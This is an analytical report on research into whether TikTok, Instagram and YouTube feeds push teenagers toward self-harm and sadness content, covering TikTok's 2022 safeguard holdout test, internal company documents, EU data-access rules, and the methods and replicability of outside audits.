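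People who had first seen the websites by accident were much less likely to report exposure again a year later, while those who had gone because they were embarrassed, wanted privacy or had nobody to ask were more likely to. This result may not apply to feeds, because people have to decide to return to a website, whereas a feed can show another such video to someone who saw the first one by accident.

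Experiments avoid reverse causation because researchers decide who sees what, but they can't ethically show teenagers suicide videos for weeks. The closest evidence involves milder outcomes. PsyPost's *The disturbing impact of exposure to 8 minutes of TikTok videos* reports an experiment in which women watched less than ten minutes of TikTok videos promoting anorexia. They became less satisfied with their bodies than women in a control group and agreed more with society's ideals of appearance. This is good evidence of an immediate effect on how women see themselves, but it doesn't show that the effect lasts or that videos about self-harm make people harm themselves. An ethical experiment could instead filter self-harm content out of half of the volunteers' feeds and compare the two groups some months later.

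Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, describes a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents in which addiction-like use of social media and depressive symptoms appeared to reinforce each other, particularly among girls. The study concerns habits of use rather than self-harm content, but it suggests why the question of which came first may have no single answer.

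*Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed about 5,300 people, nearly all with a history of self-harm. About three-quarters of those with that history said that seeing self-harm content online had led them to harm themselves more severely. They can't know what they would have done otherwise, and the survey doesn't represent all viewers. But until there is better evidence, so many reports from people at high risk are a good reason not to recommend self-harm videos to them.

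### Comfort from the same videos

The case for leaving some of this content available rests mostly on what people say they get from it. In the 2023 round of the Oxford survey, about two-thirds of the students who had searched for self-harm content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support or people with similar experiences. In a survey by the eating disorder charity Beat, 77% of respondents thought online spaces could be positive for people with eating disorders. The 31 British adults interviewed for Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people* described finding support and recovery content on the same platforms that kept recommending diet and appearance videos to them.

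Evidence that people benefit from this support is harder to find than evidence that they want it. Griffiths and colleagues found no relationship between how many recovery videos people received and how severe their eating disorder symptoms were, but with 42 participants, the study could reliably detect only a fairly strong one. In the survey of people with a history of self-harm, 1.5% said that seeing or sharing self-harm content improved their mood, while 35% said it made it worse. But mood may be the wrong measure for someone who wants to feel less alone or to learn how another person got help.

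More than half of the respondents said a video's effect depended on how they were feeling at the time. Since the same video could comfort a user at one time and hurt them at another, a platform can't protect users just by sorting videos into helpful and harmful ones. It could still limit how many videos on the topic it shows in a row, and let users turn the topic off.

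## Companies' own experiments, documents and legal disclosures

In December 2021, TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos that could be harmful when someone watches many of them. It did not announce that it would withhold the new safeguard from about 10% of its US users, roughly 15 million people, to measure its effect. Bloomberg Businessweek revealed this in August 2026 from a confidential TikTok document, and a letter from two senators, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), sets out the main facts.

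### What a company can do that auditors can't

Outside auditors can randomise their own test accounts, but not real people. A company can let chance decide which version of the feed each user gets. With millions of users, the two groups will be almost identical in age, mood and viewing habits, even though the company never measures anyone's mood. If their feeds then differ, the new version is the reason:

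effect of the safeguard = average outcome with it − average outcome without it

The experiment could measure the share of videos in the feed that are about sadness, or the share of users who spend at least one day in a feed made up mostly of such videos. The holdout group's figure is useful even without comparing it with the other group's, because it shows how common rabbit holes are when nothing restrains them, which outsiders have had to guess.

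The method is also limited to measuring one change to the recommender system, not the system as a whole. If the two groups had similar feeds, that could mean few users were in rabbit holes to begin with, or that many were and the safeguard didn't get them out.

### The 2022 holdout

TikTok wrote the 14-page document in March 2023, after Businessweek had asked about teenagers' safety, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*. It later handed the document over in litigation, and a court sealed it. The test, which the company called a "backtest", ran for up to a year. TikTok wanted to know whether the safer feed made the app less "sticky", meaning that people would use it less. Carville (2026) reports in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* that TikTok described the decision in the document as "a delicate balance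 across safety and the ability to measure impact on DAU", or daily active users.

According to The Next Web, TikTok kept the test's holdout group on the old version, while according to Carville, it switched the safeguard off for them. In the first case these users' feeds stayed the same, but in the second they may have become worse on the day the test began. Either way, about one American user in ten lacked a protection that TikTok had designed for them.

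The test also complicates outside audits. If new accounts could land in the holdout group, a researcher who opened five American test accounts while it was running had a 41% chance of getting at least one without the safeguard. Two accounts following the same script could then get different feeds because only one had the safeguard, and the researcher would have had no way of knowing.

### Chase Nasca's last two weeks

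On January 25, 2022, TikTok's system randomly placed Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, in the holdout group. He died by suicide the next month. TikTok later reviewed the 7,563 videos he had viewed in his last two weeks, an average of 540 a day. It found that 73% had themes such as sadness or personal struggles, and that nearly 10%, or roughly 50 a day, broke its rules. The Record's *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* specifies that these were the rules against normalising suicide or self-harm. The Next Web describes the 73% as videos that did not break the rules, in which case the two groups together made up about 83% of what he saw.

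By TikTok's own count, this real teenager's feed was nearly as concentrated as the most extreme test feeds, although the company has repeatedly objected that researchers' test accounts don't behave like real teenagers. The objection could still be right about most teenagers. TikTok reviewed this account because its owner had died, so the case doesn't show how many others were like it.

The review is weaker evidence of escalation. A two-week total doesn't show whether the feed was darker at the end than at the beginning, or how it compared with his feed in December. "Sadness or personal struggles" is also a broad label, and TikTok has not published the share of such videos in an average 16-year-old's feed, so it is unclear whether his feed was extraordinary or TikTok has a much wider problem.

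TikTok's reviewers seem to have thought the safeguard would have helped him. They explained the "onslaught" of dark videos by noting that the company's prevention strategies "did not take effect on this user by design". They knew the system far better than any outsider, but they were explaining one feed after the fact, and the safeguard did not prevent similar feeds on Amnesty International's French test accounts in 2025. The holdout also does not excuse the videos that broke the rules, which moderators should have kept out of every feed.

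His being in the holdout group doesn't show whether the feed contributed to his death. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, a group of 15 million would have around 2,100 suicides a year, though the figure for TikTok would differ because its users are younger than the population. Deaths in the holdout group would therefore be expected even if the safeguard made no difference. Comparing suicide rates in the two groups would be more informative, and audits with test accounts can't do this. If researchers could link both groups to death records, a year-long test of this size would probably reveal a difference of about 6% or more.

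Senator Marsha Blackburn told Bloomberg that Chase had been a happy boy with no mental health issues until the videos changed him. That may be true, but a viewing record can't confirm it. His parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and an appeal is pending. The ruling was about immunity and did not decide whether the videos caused his death.

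### Was the test wrong?

The senators called the experiment "depraved", though they accepted in the same letter that testing whether a measure works is common practice. The argument for holdout groups is that safety features often don't do what people assume. For example, *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) describes documents from a state lawsuit showing that TikTok tested a prompt that appears after 60 minutes of use. With the prompt, teenagers' time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Without a test, parents and regulators might reasonably have believed that the prompt cut use to an hour.

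This argument supports running some kind of test, but it doesn't justify the one TikTok ran. A medical trial that withholds a treatment from children needs consent, an ethics review and rules for stopping early. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Chase or his parents knew he was in an experiment. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team, who worked there at the time, told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that TikTok should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos from the experiment.

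He has a strong point about the size. Suppose that about 1% of users have at least one day in a feed made up mostly of sad videos. This is how precisely TikTok could measure the difference between the two groups:

| Users without the safeguard | Margin of error on the difference |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | ±0.06 percentage points |
| 1.8 million | ±0.015 percentage points |
| 15 million | ±0.005 percentage points |

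A group of 100,000 would be enough to tell whether the safeguard had cut the rate from 1% to 0.9%. Holding out 15 million people makes it possible to detect far smaller changes, which matter more to someone forecasting daily active users than to someone checking whether a protection works.

TikTok's reviewers recommended shrinking the holdout group to less than 1% of users and the test to seven days. They noted that 1% would still leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. The two changes together would still cut the total time users spend without it by more than 99%. A week is probably long enough to see whether the update breaks up clusters of sad videos, but too short to measure slower effects, such as changes in mood.

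Whether TikTok should have left out minors is harder to judge. Doing so would have protected Chase, but TikTok would then have had no randomised evidence on whether the safeguard worked for teenagers, the group it most needed to protect. TikTok could instead have given every minor some protection and compared a stricter version with a milder one.

TikTok says that the 2022 test was routine and that it has since refined its testing. It did not directly address the former employee's criticisms.

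### The number nobody outside has seen

TikTok has not published the difference between the two groups, so nobody outside the company knows how well the safeguard worked. The company had the viewing data to calculate the difference, but it is unclear whether anyone did, because the published extracts are mostly about one user and how the test affected use of the app.

Blackburn and her fellow senator Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok 13 questions on August 19, 2026, with answers due September 1. In the ninth, the most important for anyone studying rabbit holes, they asked what the experiment had shown about the safeguard's effectiveness and requested the full results for both groups. They also asked how many minors of each age were in each group, which metrics TikTok had used, whether it had assessed the risks beforehand, and whether it still withholds safety features from minors to measure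 the effect on its business.

A TikTok spokesperson had already told Bloomberg for the original story that "our hearts break for any family that experienced a tragic loss", and that the company is "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users" and invests heavily in detecting and removing content that breaks its rules. The statement addresses the 10% of Chase's videos that broke the rules, but not the 73% that the safeguard was meant to break up.

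TikTok doesn't appear to have answered the 13 questions publicly. The day after the deadline, *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* (Roman, 2026) reported that Blumenthal was demanding answers. A few days later, Businessweek made the internal document public, according to Cretalive's *Bloomberg* (2026). TikTok had meanwhile withdrawn from a public meeting with a House committee about national security. *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions* (Levine, 2026) recounts that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, told Bloomberg the company had said it couldn't answer questions on child safety in light of Meta's settlement with state attorneys general. Moolenaar said nobody had planned to ask about child safety.

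In May 2023, two months after its review of Chase's account, TikTok told Congress in writing that it did not believe use of the app had caused anyone to die by suicide, but it did not mention the backtest.

### Employees' own test accounts

TikTok's staff had been running their own informal audits well before the holdout test. The audits became public by accident after 14 attorneys general sued the company in October 2024. They had blacked out the internal material in their complaints, but Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and a reporter could recover the text by copying and pasting it. A judge then sealed the complaint, but NPR had already reviewed about 30 pages.

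One employee followed several accounts that posted sad videos and wrote that "it took me 20 mins to drop into 'negative' filter bubble". The employee had been in good spirits but said the density of negative videos lowered their mood. Another noted that many videos mentioned suicide. In a 2020 safety presentation, employees warned that the app could serve potentially harmful content "expeditiously".

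These tests are weaker measurements than the outside audits. Allyn and colleagues mention no control accounts and no coding scheme. The employee with the 20-minute result also followed sad accounts, which is an explicit signal of interest, so that time isn't comparable with the times for accounts that only lingered on videos. TikTok's objection that test accounts don't reflect real use, if correct, would also apply to its employees' accounts. The tests matter more as evidence of what the company knew, because its staff had described the problem from experience before most of the outside audits existed.

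According to another internal document, users are in filter bubbles "after 30 minutes of use in one sitting". The sentence doesn't specify a topic, and TikTok defined a filter bubble as a state in which someone encounters only information and opinions that reinforce their beliefs. A feed of cooking videos might fit that definition better than a feed of sad ones. The figure is therefore at most a company estimate of how fast feeds become concentrated in general, not of how fast they fill with depressive content.

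A third number from the same lawsuit, 35 minutes, is an estimate of how quickly users become addicted, not a measure of rabbit holes. TikTok had worked out that people form a habit after 260 videos. Kentucky's investigators multiplied that by eight seconds, which they gave as the length of a short TikTok video, and concluded that an average user "is likely to become addicted" in under 35 minutes. But the average video is longer than eight seconds, and a habit isn't necessarily an addiction.

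The documents are more useful on moderation. An automated system checks videos first, and human moderators review them only after they reach a certain number of views. One internal study found self-harm videos that had passed 75,000 views before TikTok identified and removed them. This supports the idea that the Wall Street Journal's test accounts were shown more unvetted videos as their feeds narrowed.

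TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He is right that the public has seen only what the state's lawyers chose to quote, and that some of it predates the safeguard. The company could fix both problems by releasing the full documents. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) describes newer court records, which mainly concern other dangers, such as sexual content involving minors, but also show employees warning that under-18s were using loopholes to reach age-restricted content.

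### What Meta found on Instagram

In October 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on a Meta study that resembled the data donation research but didn't require anyone to donate data. During the 2023–2024 school year, Meta's researchers asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then reviewed a sample of what each had seen over three months.

| Share of what they saw on Instagram | 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies | Other teenagers |
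|---|---|---|
| Content close to promoting eating disorders | 10.5% | 3.3% |
| Mature, risky, cruel or distressing content | 27% | 13.6% |

Because Meta keeps a record of what it shows people, its researchers could link users' feelings to what they saw on Instagram. Outsiders can't do this with the files that Instagram users can download. The study wasn't an experiment, and the researchers wrote that they couldn't establish which caused which, since unhappy teenagers may look for such posts. They also found that Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of the sensitive content in the sample. A platform can't limit how much of this material appears in a row if its software can't recognise it.

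Another Meta project came closer to testing whether using Facebook affects mental health. According to a court filing unsealed in November 2025, people who stopped using Facebook for a week in a study with the research firm Nielsen reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accuse Meta of burying the result, while Meta says it ended the project because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, which may have affected how they said they felt. They also gave up all of Facebook, so the result can't be attributed to recommendations.

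Whistleblowers have made similar accusations about other research, which the Senate Judiciary Committee examined at its *Hidden Harms* hearing (2025). Even if every accusation is wrong, the studies that reach the public are unlikely to be typical of those that exist, because companies have reason to publish reassuring results and plaintiffs have reason to quote alarming ones.

### What European law can bring out

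In the United States, most of this evidence has come from lawsuits, leaks and one faulty redaction. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users there to assess every year the risks their systems pose to children and to mental well-being, take steps to reduce them, and publish the assessment. TikTok's assessments list breaking up clusters of repetitive content as one of these steps. The obvious way to show that this safeguard works, rather than just describe it, would be to compare users who have it with users who don't.

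The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, opened formal proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and listed "rabbit hole effects" among the risks it would investigate. In February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches the act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised recommender system. TikTok can contest this before any final decision, and fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The finding concerns compulsive use, which differs from escalation because it can involve harmless videos. Rabbit holes were a separate part of the same investigation.

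Regulators seem to use outside audits more as a reason to investigate than as proof. When the Commission announced its preliminary finding, it said it had relied on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and replies to questions, along with scientific research and interviews with experts. It did not single out any audit. The Paris prosecutor cited Amnesty's 2023 report, among other material, when opening a criminal investigation into TikTok in November 2025, and the Wall Street Journal's investigation came before an inquiry by American state attorneys general. Using audits this way is sensible, because results from three test accounts can justify asking a company for its records, which regulators can then use to check whether those accounts were typical.

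Researchers can also request records themselves under Article 40 of the act. One part covers data already public, such as view counts and captions. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had made even this data too hard to get. Public data shows how many people watched a video, but not what else was in their feeds.

The more promising part, which took effect the same month, lets "vetted researchers" apply for data that platforms keep private. They apply through a national regulator and must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. If the regulator approves, it sends the request to the platform, which can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security. The Commission's rules give examples of data researchers can request, including individual users' viewing histories and the results of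 A/B tests.

So a researcher could now ask TikTok for the results of a holdout test like the one in 2022, but the research must concern risks in the EU, and TikTok ran the 2022 test on Americans. Article 40 also covers only data that a platform already has, so a researcher can't use it to order a new experiment. A simpler request would avoid both problems. The researcher could ask what share of European accounts with a stated age of 13 to 17 had at least one day last year on which more than half of the feed was about sadness, self-harm or suicide. TikTok labelled 7,563 videos by theme for one boy's account. It would need software to label enough videos to answer this question, and someone would have to check the software's mistakes, but researchers would then have a measurement of how many teenagers end up in such feeds instead of guesses.

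## Why reported speeds differ, and whether the findings repeat

Until a platform releases such a measurement, the public has to rely on outside audits. The time they report for a feed to change ranges from under three minutes to about eight hours of scrolling. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the auditors chose to measure.

Estimates marked with an asterisk in the table assume seven to ten seconds per video, roughly the pace of Amnesty International's manually scrolled accounts in 2023 and the Wall Street Journal's best-known bot.

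| Audit | Signal sent | Reported time | Videos seen | Label used | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deadly by Design*, fastest account | Watching for 10 seconds, liking | 2 min 38 s | 15–25* | Suicide, judged by people | First video |
| Amnesty International, 2023, by hand, US | Rewatching | Under 3 min | 20 | Mental health, judged by a person | Start of a stretch averaging 57% |
| Amnesty International, 2023, by hand, Kenya | Rewatching | 20 min | 120–170* | Mental health, judged by a person | Start of a stretch averaging 72% |
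| Amnesty International, 2025, by hand, France | Watching twice | 15–20 min | 90–170* | Mental health, judged by people | Almost the whole feed |
| Wall Street Journal, 2021 | Lingering, replaying | 36 min | 224 | Sadness or depression | Start of a stretch at 93% |
| Jamie and colleagues, 2026 | Searching, then lingering | Several days, at 12 min a day | 40 a day | Mental health, judged by a language model | Levelling off near 45% |
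| Amnesty International, 2023, by script | Rewatching videos with listed terms | 2nd to 8th hour | 500–2,000 | Listed terms | First peak |
| Baumann and colleagues, 2025 | Rewatching, liking, following | Not given | 66 (gaming), 140 (food) | Gaming or food, judged by a language model | Start of the rise |

Converting minutes to videos hardly narrows the range of reported speeds, which still runs from about 20 videos to 2,000. The conversion does clarify the audit by Jamie and colleagues, whose accounts took "several days" to level off. If that means three to five days, the feed had shown them 120 to 200 videos in an hour or less of scrolling.

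The threshold matters more. In a hypothetical feed, the share of sad videos climbs steadily from 5% to 60% over 600 videos of ten seconds each. The viewer has an even chance of seeing a sad video within the first two minutes. The share reaches a quarter after 36 minutes, half after 82 minutes and its peak after 100 minutes. An auditor could truthfully report any of these times as the speed of escalation, though the longest is 50 times the shortest. An auditor whose keyword list missed half of the sad videos would measure a peak of only 30% and report that sad videos never made up half the feed.

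Some of the fastest figures also mark the start of a period over which the auditor took an average. In Amnesty's manual US test, 57% of the videos from the 20th, three minutes in, to the end of the hour were about mental health. This doesn't show that such videos already made up more than half of the feed at three minutes, because the share could have risen from 30% then to 84% by the end.

The reported speed also depends heavily on how well the person or script running an account recognises sad videos. In Amnesty's comparison, its researcher reached a pronounced rabbit hole in under 21 minutes, while its scripts took four to five hours. The thresholds differed somewhat, but the scripts also skipped many sad videos that a person would have rewatched.

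Excluding the first-exposure figure and the keyword scripts greatly narrows the range of mental health results, to between about 20 and 225 videos, or within an hour of scrolling. These are published examples rather than typical accounts, and the Journal's 36 minutes, for instance, was among its fastest results. Some of the remaining variation is chance, since even Amnesty accounts that followed the same script peaked at very different times.

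### Watch time against likes and follows

The speeds also depend on how much weight TikTok gives each engagement signal. Boeker and Urman tested this in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) by running pairs of bots on TikTok's website in the summer of 2021. One bot in each pair followed creators, liked videos or watched some for longer, while the other only scrolled. The researchers then measured how much the two feeds differed.

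Even when two bots only scrolled, about two-thirds of the videos in one feed were missing from the other. An auditor who compares one test account with one control account will therefore find big differences whatever the test account does. The share of a feed devoted to a topic is a safer measure than the overlap between two feeds.

In Boeker and Urman's paper, following a creator had the strongest effect. Watch time and likes were so close that the abstract ranks them in one order and the results section in the other. The researchers found the effect of watch time worrying because a user can take back a like or a follow but can't "unwatch" a video.

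In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to reproduce this study and one by Vombatkere and colleagues. They also borrowed measures from a third study, on the explanations TikTok gives for its recommendations. Vombatkere and colleagues had rated watch time a medium influence. In their data, the most personalised quarter of users watched an average of 93% of each video's length, against 84% for the least personalised quarter.

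They found that watching was now the strongest signal, ahead of following. Liking had an effect only when the bot consistently liked videos on the same interests. Watching a video four times had a much stronger effect than watching it twice, which had hardly more effect than watching it once. Amnesty's accounts watched relevant videos only twice, but they skipped everything else, so they treated relevant and other videos more differently.

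This result is weaker than it looks, though Jamie and colleagues cite it as their reason for using watch time alone to signal interest in their audit. By the main measure, the feeds of accounts that watched some videos for longer became less similar to their controls' feeds by only 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. Most versions of the experiment ran once, with a single pair of accounts. Another measure, the popularity of the recommended videos, should fall as a feed becomes more personal, but it fell less for accounts that watched random videos for longer (2%) than for their controls (38%).

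The comparison was also flawed. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their bots, the watch history matched the bots' activity almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts. They were also missing for ordinary accounts that used only the website, while actions taken in the mobile app appeared as expected. Follows may have dropped in the ranking because the website no longer recorded them, even if TikTok's recommender system still gives them as much weight as before.

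The missing likes also make another result hard to interpret. For accounts that liked videos matching their interests, the share of such videos fell over about the first 1,000 videos, then rose above the share for accounts that watched them longer. Mosnar and colleagues suggest that TikTok first explores, then exploits what it has learned. But if TikTok never registered the likes, the likes can't explain the rise.

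### Why the older audits were hard to repeat

Mosnar and colleagues' replication took five months and about nine person-months of work. Boeker and Urman had published their code, but it lacked essential parts such as the description of the database. The link to Vombatkere and colleagues' code no longer worked. The papers omitted details such as how long a bot should watch a video, and some descriptions didn't match the code. Mosnar and colleagues found setups in which a bot watched the videos it was supposed to like for less time than the others, which could have reversed the signal.

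Some of the bots' instructions were out of date by 2025. One of the 2021 bots was set up with an interest in that summer's European football championship, and TikTok was unlikely to recommend many videos about it four years later. By then, about a quarter of what the bots encountered was advertising and one item in 20 was a livestream, far more than in the earlier studies. The structure of the web pages also changed several times during the replication, and each change could break the software.

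Because of all this, Mosnar and colleagues had to change the code, the interests, the watch times and the measures. When a result differed from the original, they couldn't tell whether a change in TikTok or a change in the test had caused it. For example, they report that the similarity between feeds of identical accounts fell from 35% to 10% in three and a half years, but the two figures measure different things. The 35% is the share of videos that two feeds had in common, while the 10% is an average similarity between the hashtags of pairs of videos. The drop therefore can't show that TikTok's feeds became more diverse.

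The choice of measure could change a result even within the replication. In a test of location, feeds from most other countries were about ten times less similar to American feeds than American feeds were to each other on a strict measure of hashtag similarity. On a lenient measure, feeds from those countries were about 65% similar to American feeds, and American feeds were about 80% to 90% similar to each other.

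This poor record casts more doubt on audits that rank engagement signals than on the evidence for rabbit holes. None of the experiments involved sad videos, and the basic effect did repeat: accounts that watched videos on their interests for longer received a steadily rising share of them. Mosnar and colleagues also repeated some tests within a short period, using new accounts, and found no significant differences.

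### TikTok's American joint venture

Audits of TikTok in the United States now face a bigger change, because in January 2026 ByteDance transferred the American operation to a joint venture in which it kept a 19.9% stake. ByteDance still owns the algorithm and lets the venture adjust it for American users, according to Fortune (2026).

The Justice Department's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026) quotes a letter from March in which the venture's general counsel wrote that the venture was "retraining, testing, and updating" the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. The letter was part of an effort to show that the app no longer belonged to ByteDance, so the venture had a reason to make the changes sound substantial. The Justice Department relied on the letter and did not report any tests of the feed.

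It is unclear how much has changed. In May, Senator Markey (2026) complained that the venture had published no timeline or status update. He asked whether the retraining would cover the whole recommendation system or only parts of it, and whether it would use behavioural data or only profile information. A model trained on a different group of viewers could group different videos together, because it learns which videos are similar from who watches them. The venture also controls content moderation, according to a Congressional Research Service analysis summarised by Legis1, a political news service. American feeds could therefore contain more or fewer harmful videos even if the ranking stayed the same.

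Jamie and colleagues finished collecting data on 7 January, about two weeks before the venture announced its launch, so their results, like those of every earlier American audit, apply to the recommender before the transfer. *The Looks Trap*, published in November, pooled accounts from the United States, Britain and Ireland. If its tests took place after the transfer, its totals may combine results from two versions of the recommender.

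Researchers could test whether the transfer affected feeds by rerunning Amnesty's 2023 experiment in both the United States and Kenya, with the same updated list of terms. If the American feeds had changed much more than the Kenyan ones, the transfer would be a likely reason. Rerunning it only in the United States wouldn't separate the transfer's effects from those of three years of other changes.

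### Suspended accounts, borrowed locations and empty histories

TikTok tries to remove bots, so the accounts that survive may not be typical. It banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and another 15 afterwards. Judging by the design of the experiments, there were about 42 accounts, so TikTok eventually banned nearly half. In Italy, it banned accounts so quickly that the audit couldn't go ahead.

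Most of the later bans hit accounts that only watched videos and never liked or followed anything. Auditors of mental health content often use such accounts. TikTok could also leave an account open but treat it as suspicious, which would change the feed without the researcher knowing. Mosnar and colleagues requested the account's data afterwards, which is a useful check but can't rule this out.

The tools that disguise a bot's location can cause errors. Mosnar and colleagues found that some of their proxy servers, which relay a bot's traffic through another country, weren't in the country the provider had promised. They suspect this led to some of the bans. A wrong location could also produce a misleading feed, since location strongly affected recommendations both in their audit and in Boeker and Urman's. If several accounts share a phone or browser profile, TikTok might also link them and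 let one account's history affect another's feed. Jamie and colleagues gave each account its own device identifiers to prevent this.

Nearly all of these audits start with new accounts, which makes them easier to compare but less like the accounts most teenagers use. When a new account lingers on a sad video, TikTok has no other viewing history to base its recommendations on. A teenager who has spent two years watching football and make-up videos may need to linger on many more sad videos before her feed shifts toward them. But if her history already includes sad videos she watched when she was lonely, TikTok may bring them back faster. Tests on new accounts can't show which is more common.

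News can also change what a feed shows. If a celebrity's suicide fills TikTok with tributes, the app will show every account more videos about suicide that week, whatever its viewing history. Researchers could detect this by running a control account at the same time. The hand-scrolled audits had none, so an unusual week could have affected their results without anyone noticing.

Even with a complete record of a feed, a second team may be unable to check how the first team labelled the videos, because some may no longer be available. Amnesty found that one video trivialising self-harm had disappeared within weeks of appearing in a test feed.

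### Who publishes, and who agrees

Campaign groups have produced many of the most alarming figures, and they have less reason to publish an audit that finds nothing. Suppose 20 groups each run one audit, and four find a rabbit hole. If only those four publish, every published audit will report an effect that appeared in just a fifth of all the audits. Nobody keeps a register of unpublished audits, so it is impossible to know how many there are. A group could address this by publishing its script and threshold before it opens the first account.

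There is some evidence that the published record isn't purely selective. Amnesty published two results that weakened its case, the near-absence of mental health videos from the feeds of accounts with mixed interests and the decline after its American accounts switched to darker terms. University researchers, who have no campaign to support, also found that lingering on a topic fills the feed with it. Jamie and colleagues found this for mental health, and others for cooking, gaming and sports betting. Academics have their own reasons to prefer positive results, but a finding that TikTok's feed ignored lingering would also have made an interesting paper.

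The two groups aren't entirely independent, because Kaplan, who led the audit of cooking and betting videos, also helped Amnesty with its 2025 replays. Jamie and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, provide a more independent check.

Their 45% is also close to the peaks of 40% to 55% on Amnesty's American accounts, but this is partly a coincidence. Amnesty's count of listed terms missed many relevant videos, while the language model in the later audit flagged many irrelevant ones. The findings agree only on the direction of the change in concentration, not its size. The university audits offer much less support for the campaign groups' claims that the videos become more severe.

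### Instagram, YouTube and other languages

Most of the evidence comes from TikTok. Some audits of Instagram and YouTube Shorts existed by 2025, although Mosnar and colleagues wrote that year that there were none. The Molly Rose Foundation tested Instagram Reels with an account that had already spent months viewing harmful posts. Eltaher and colleagues covered both Reels and Shorts, but their accounts showed no particular interest in sadness. The experiment with copied watch histories concerned political videos on YouTube's desktop site. None of these studies can show how quickly a new viewer who lingers on sad Reels or Shorts would get more of them.

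TikTok, Reels and Shorts are similar enough in design that the same feedback loop is plausible on all three. But they may differ in how much weight they give watch time, how well they detect harmful videos and how often they interrupt a run of similar ones, so a speed measured on TikTok shouldn't be applied to the other two.

Most tests of sad videos have also been in English. Amnesty's French accounts are an important exception, but there were only three. Studies in Italy, Sweden and China measured other kinds of harm or used accounts that didn't linger on sad videos. Amnesty's automated audit covered Kenya but looked only for English terms, and the Kenyan accounts often received videos by British and American creators. Amnesty warned that searching in other languages might have turned up more harmful videos, because earlier reports had found that TikTok spent far less on moderating content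 in those languages.

Auditors can't fill this gap just by changing the app's language and translating a keyword list. Boeker and Urman found that American accounts set to German or Spanish still received mostly English videos. Amnesty notes that Tagalog, one of the main languages of the Philippines, has no exact word for "depression" and that the closest term means "sadness", so a translated list would either miss videos about depression or include many about ordinary unhappiness. Auditors need native speakers to choose the terms and label the results.

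### The harm an audit can do

An audit can itself promote harmful videos, because TikTok treats a bot's engagement like anyone else's. To limit this, Amnesty's accounts only watched videos, and Mosnar and colleagues reversed their likes and follows after the study, although neither team could undo its views.

Audit accounts add a negligible share of views to popular videos, but a larger share to obscure ones, which feeds can turn to as they narrow. If ten accounts each watch a video twice, they increase its view count by 0.01% if it has 200,000 views and by 10% if it has 200. Boeker and Urman describe a theory that TikTok shows each new video to a small group first and to larger groups only if the first responds well. If that is right, a few audit accounts rewatching an obscure video about self-harm could help it reach real teenagers. Auditors can reduce this risk by using fewer accounts,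 though that also makes the results less certain.

Audits also put the people who do them at risk, because they have to watch some of the videos. Scripts can do most of the scrolling, but Amnesty still had three people code each of its 540 videos, which took 1,620 judgements. A language model can do most of the labelling. Jamie and colleagues had a person check only 100 videos, though that was too few to test the model on videos about suicide.

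The hardest conflict is between safety and openness. Mosnar and colleagues want auditors to release their code, their data and the videos their accounts encountered, and released the code and data for their own tests of harmless topics. Jamie and colleagues withheld their scripts and detailed records because someone could use them to recreate a path to harmful videos. Their caution is reasonable, but it means other researchers can't resolve the conflicting harm rates in their audit's appendix.

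A team could publish a version of its software that follows cooking videos, so that anyone could test how the accounts behave. It could share the sensitive terms and records only with researchers who agree to protect them. Those researchers could then repeat the whole audit without publishing material that a distressed teenager could use to find the videos.
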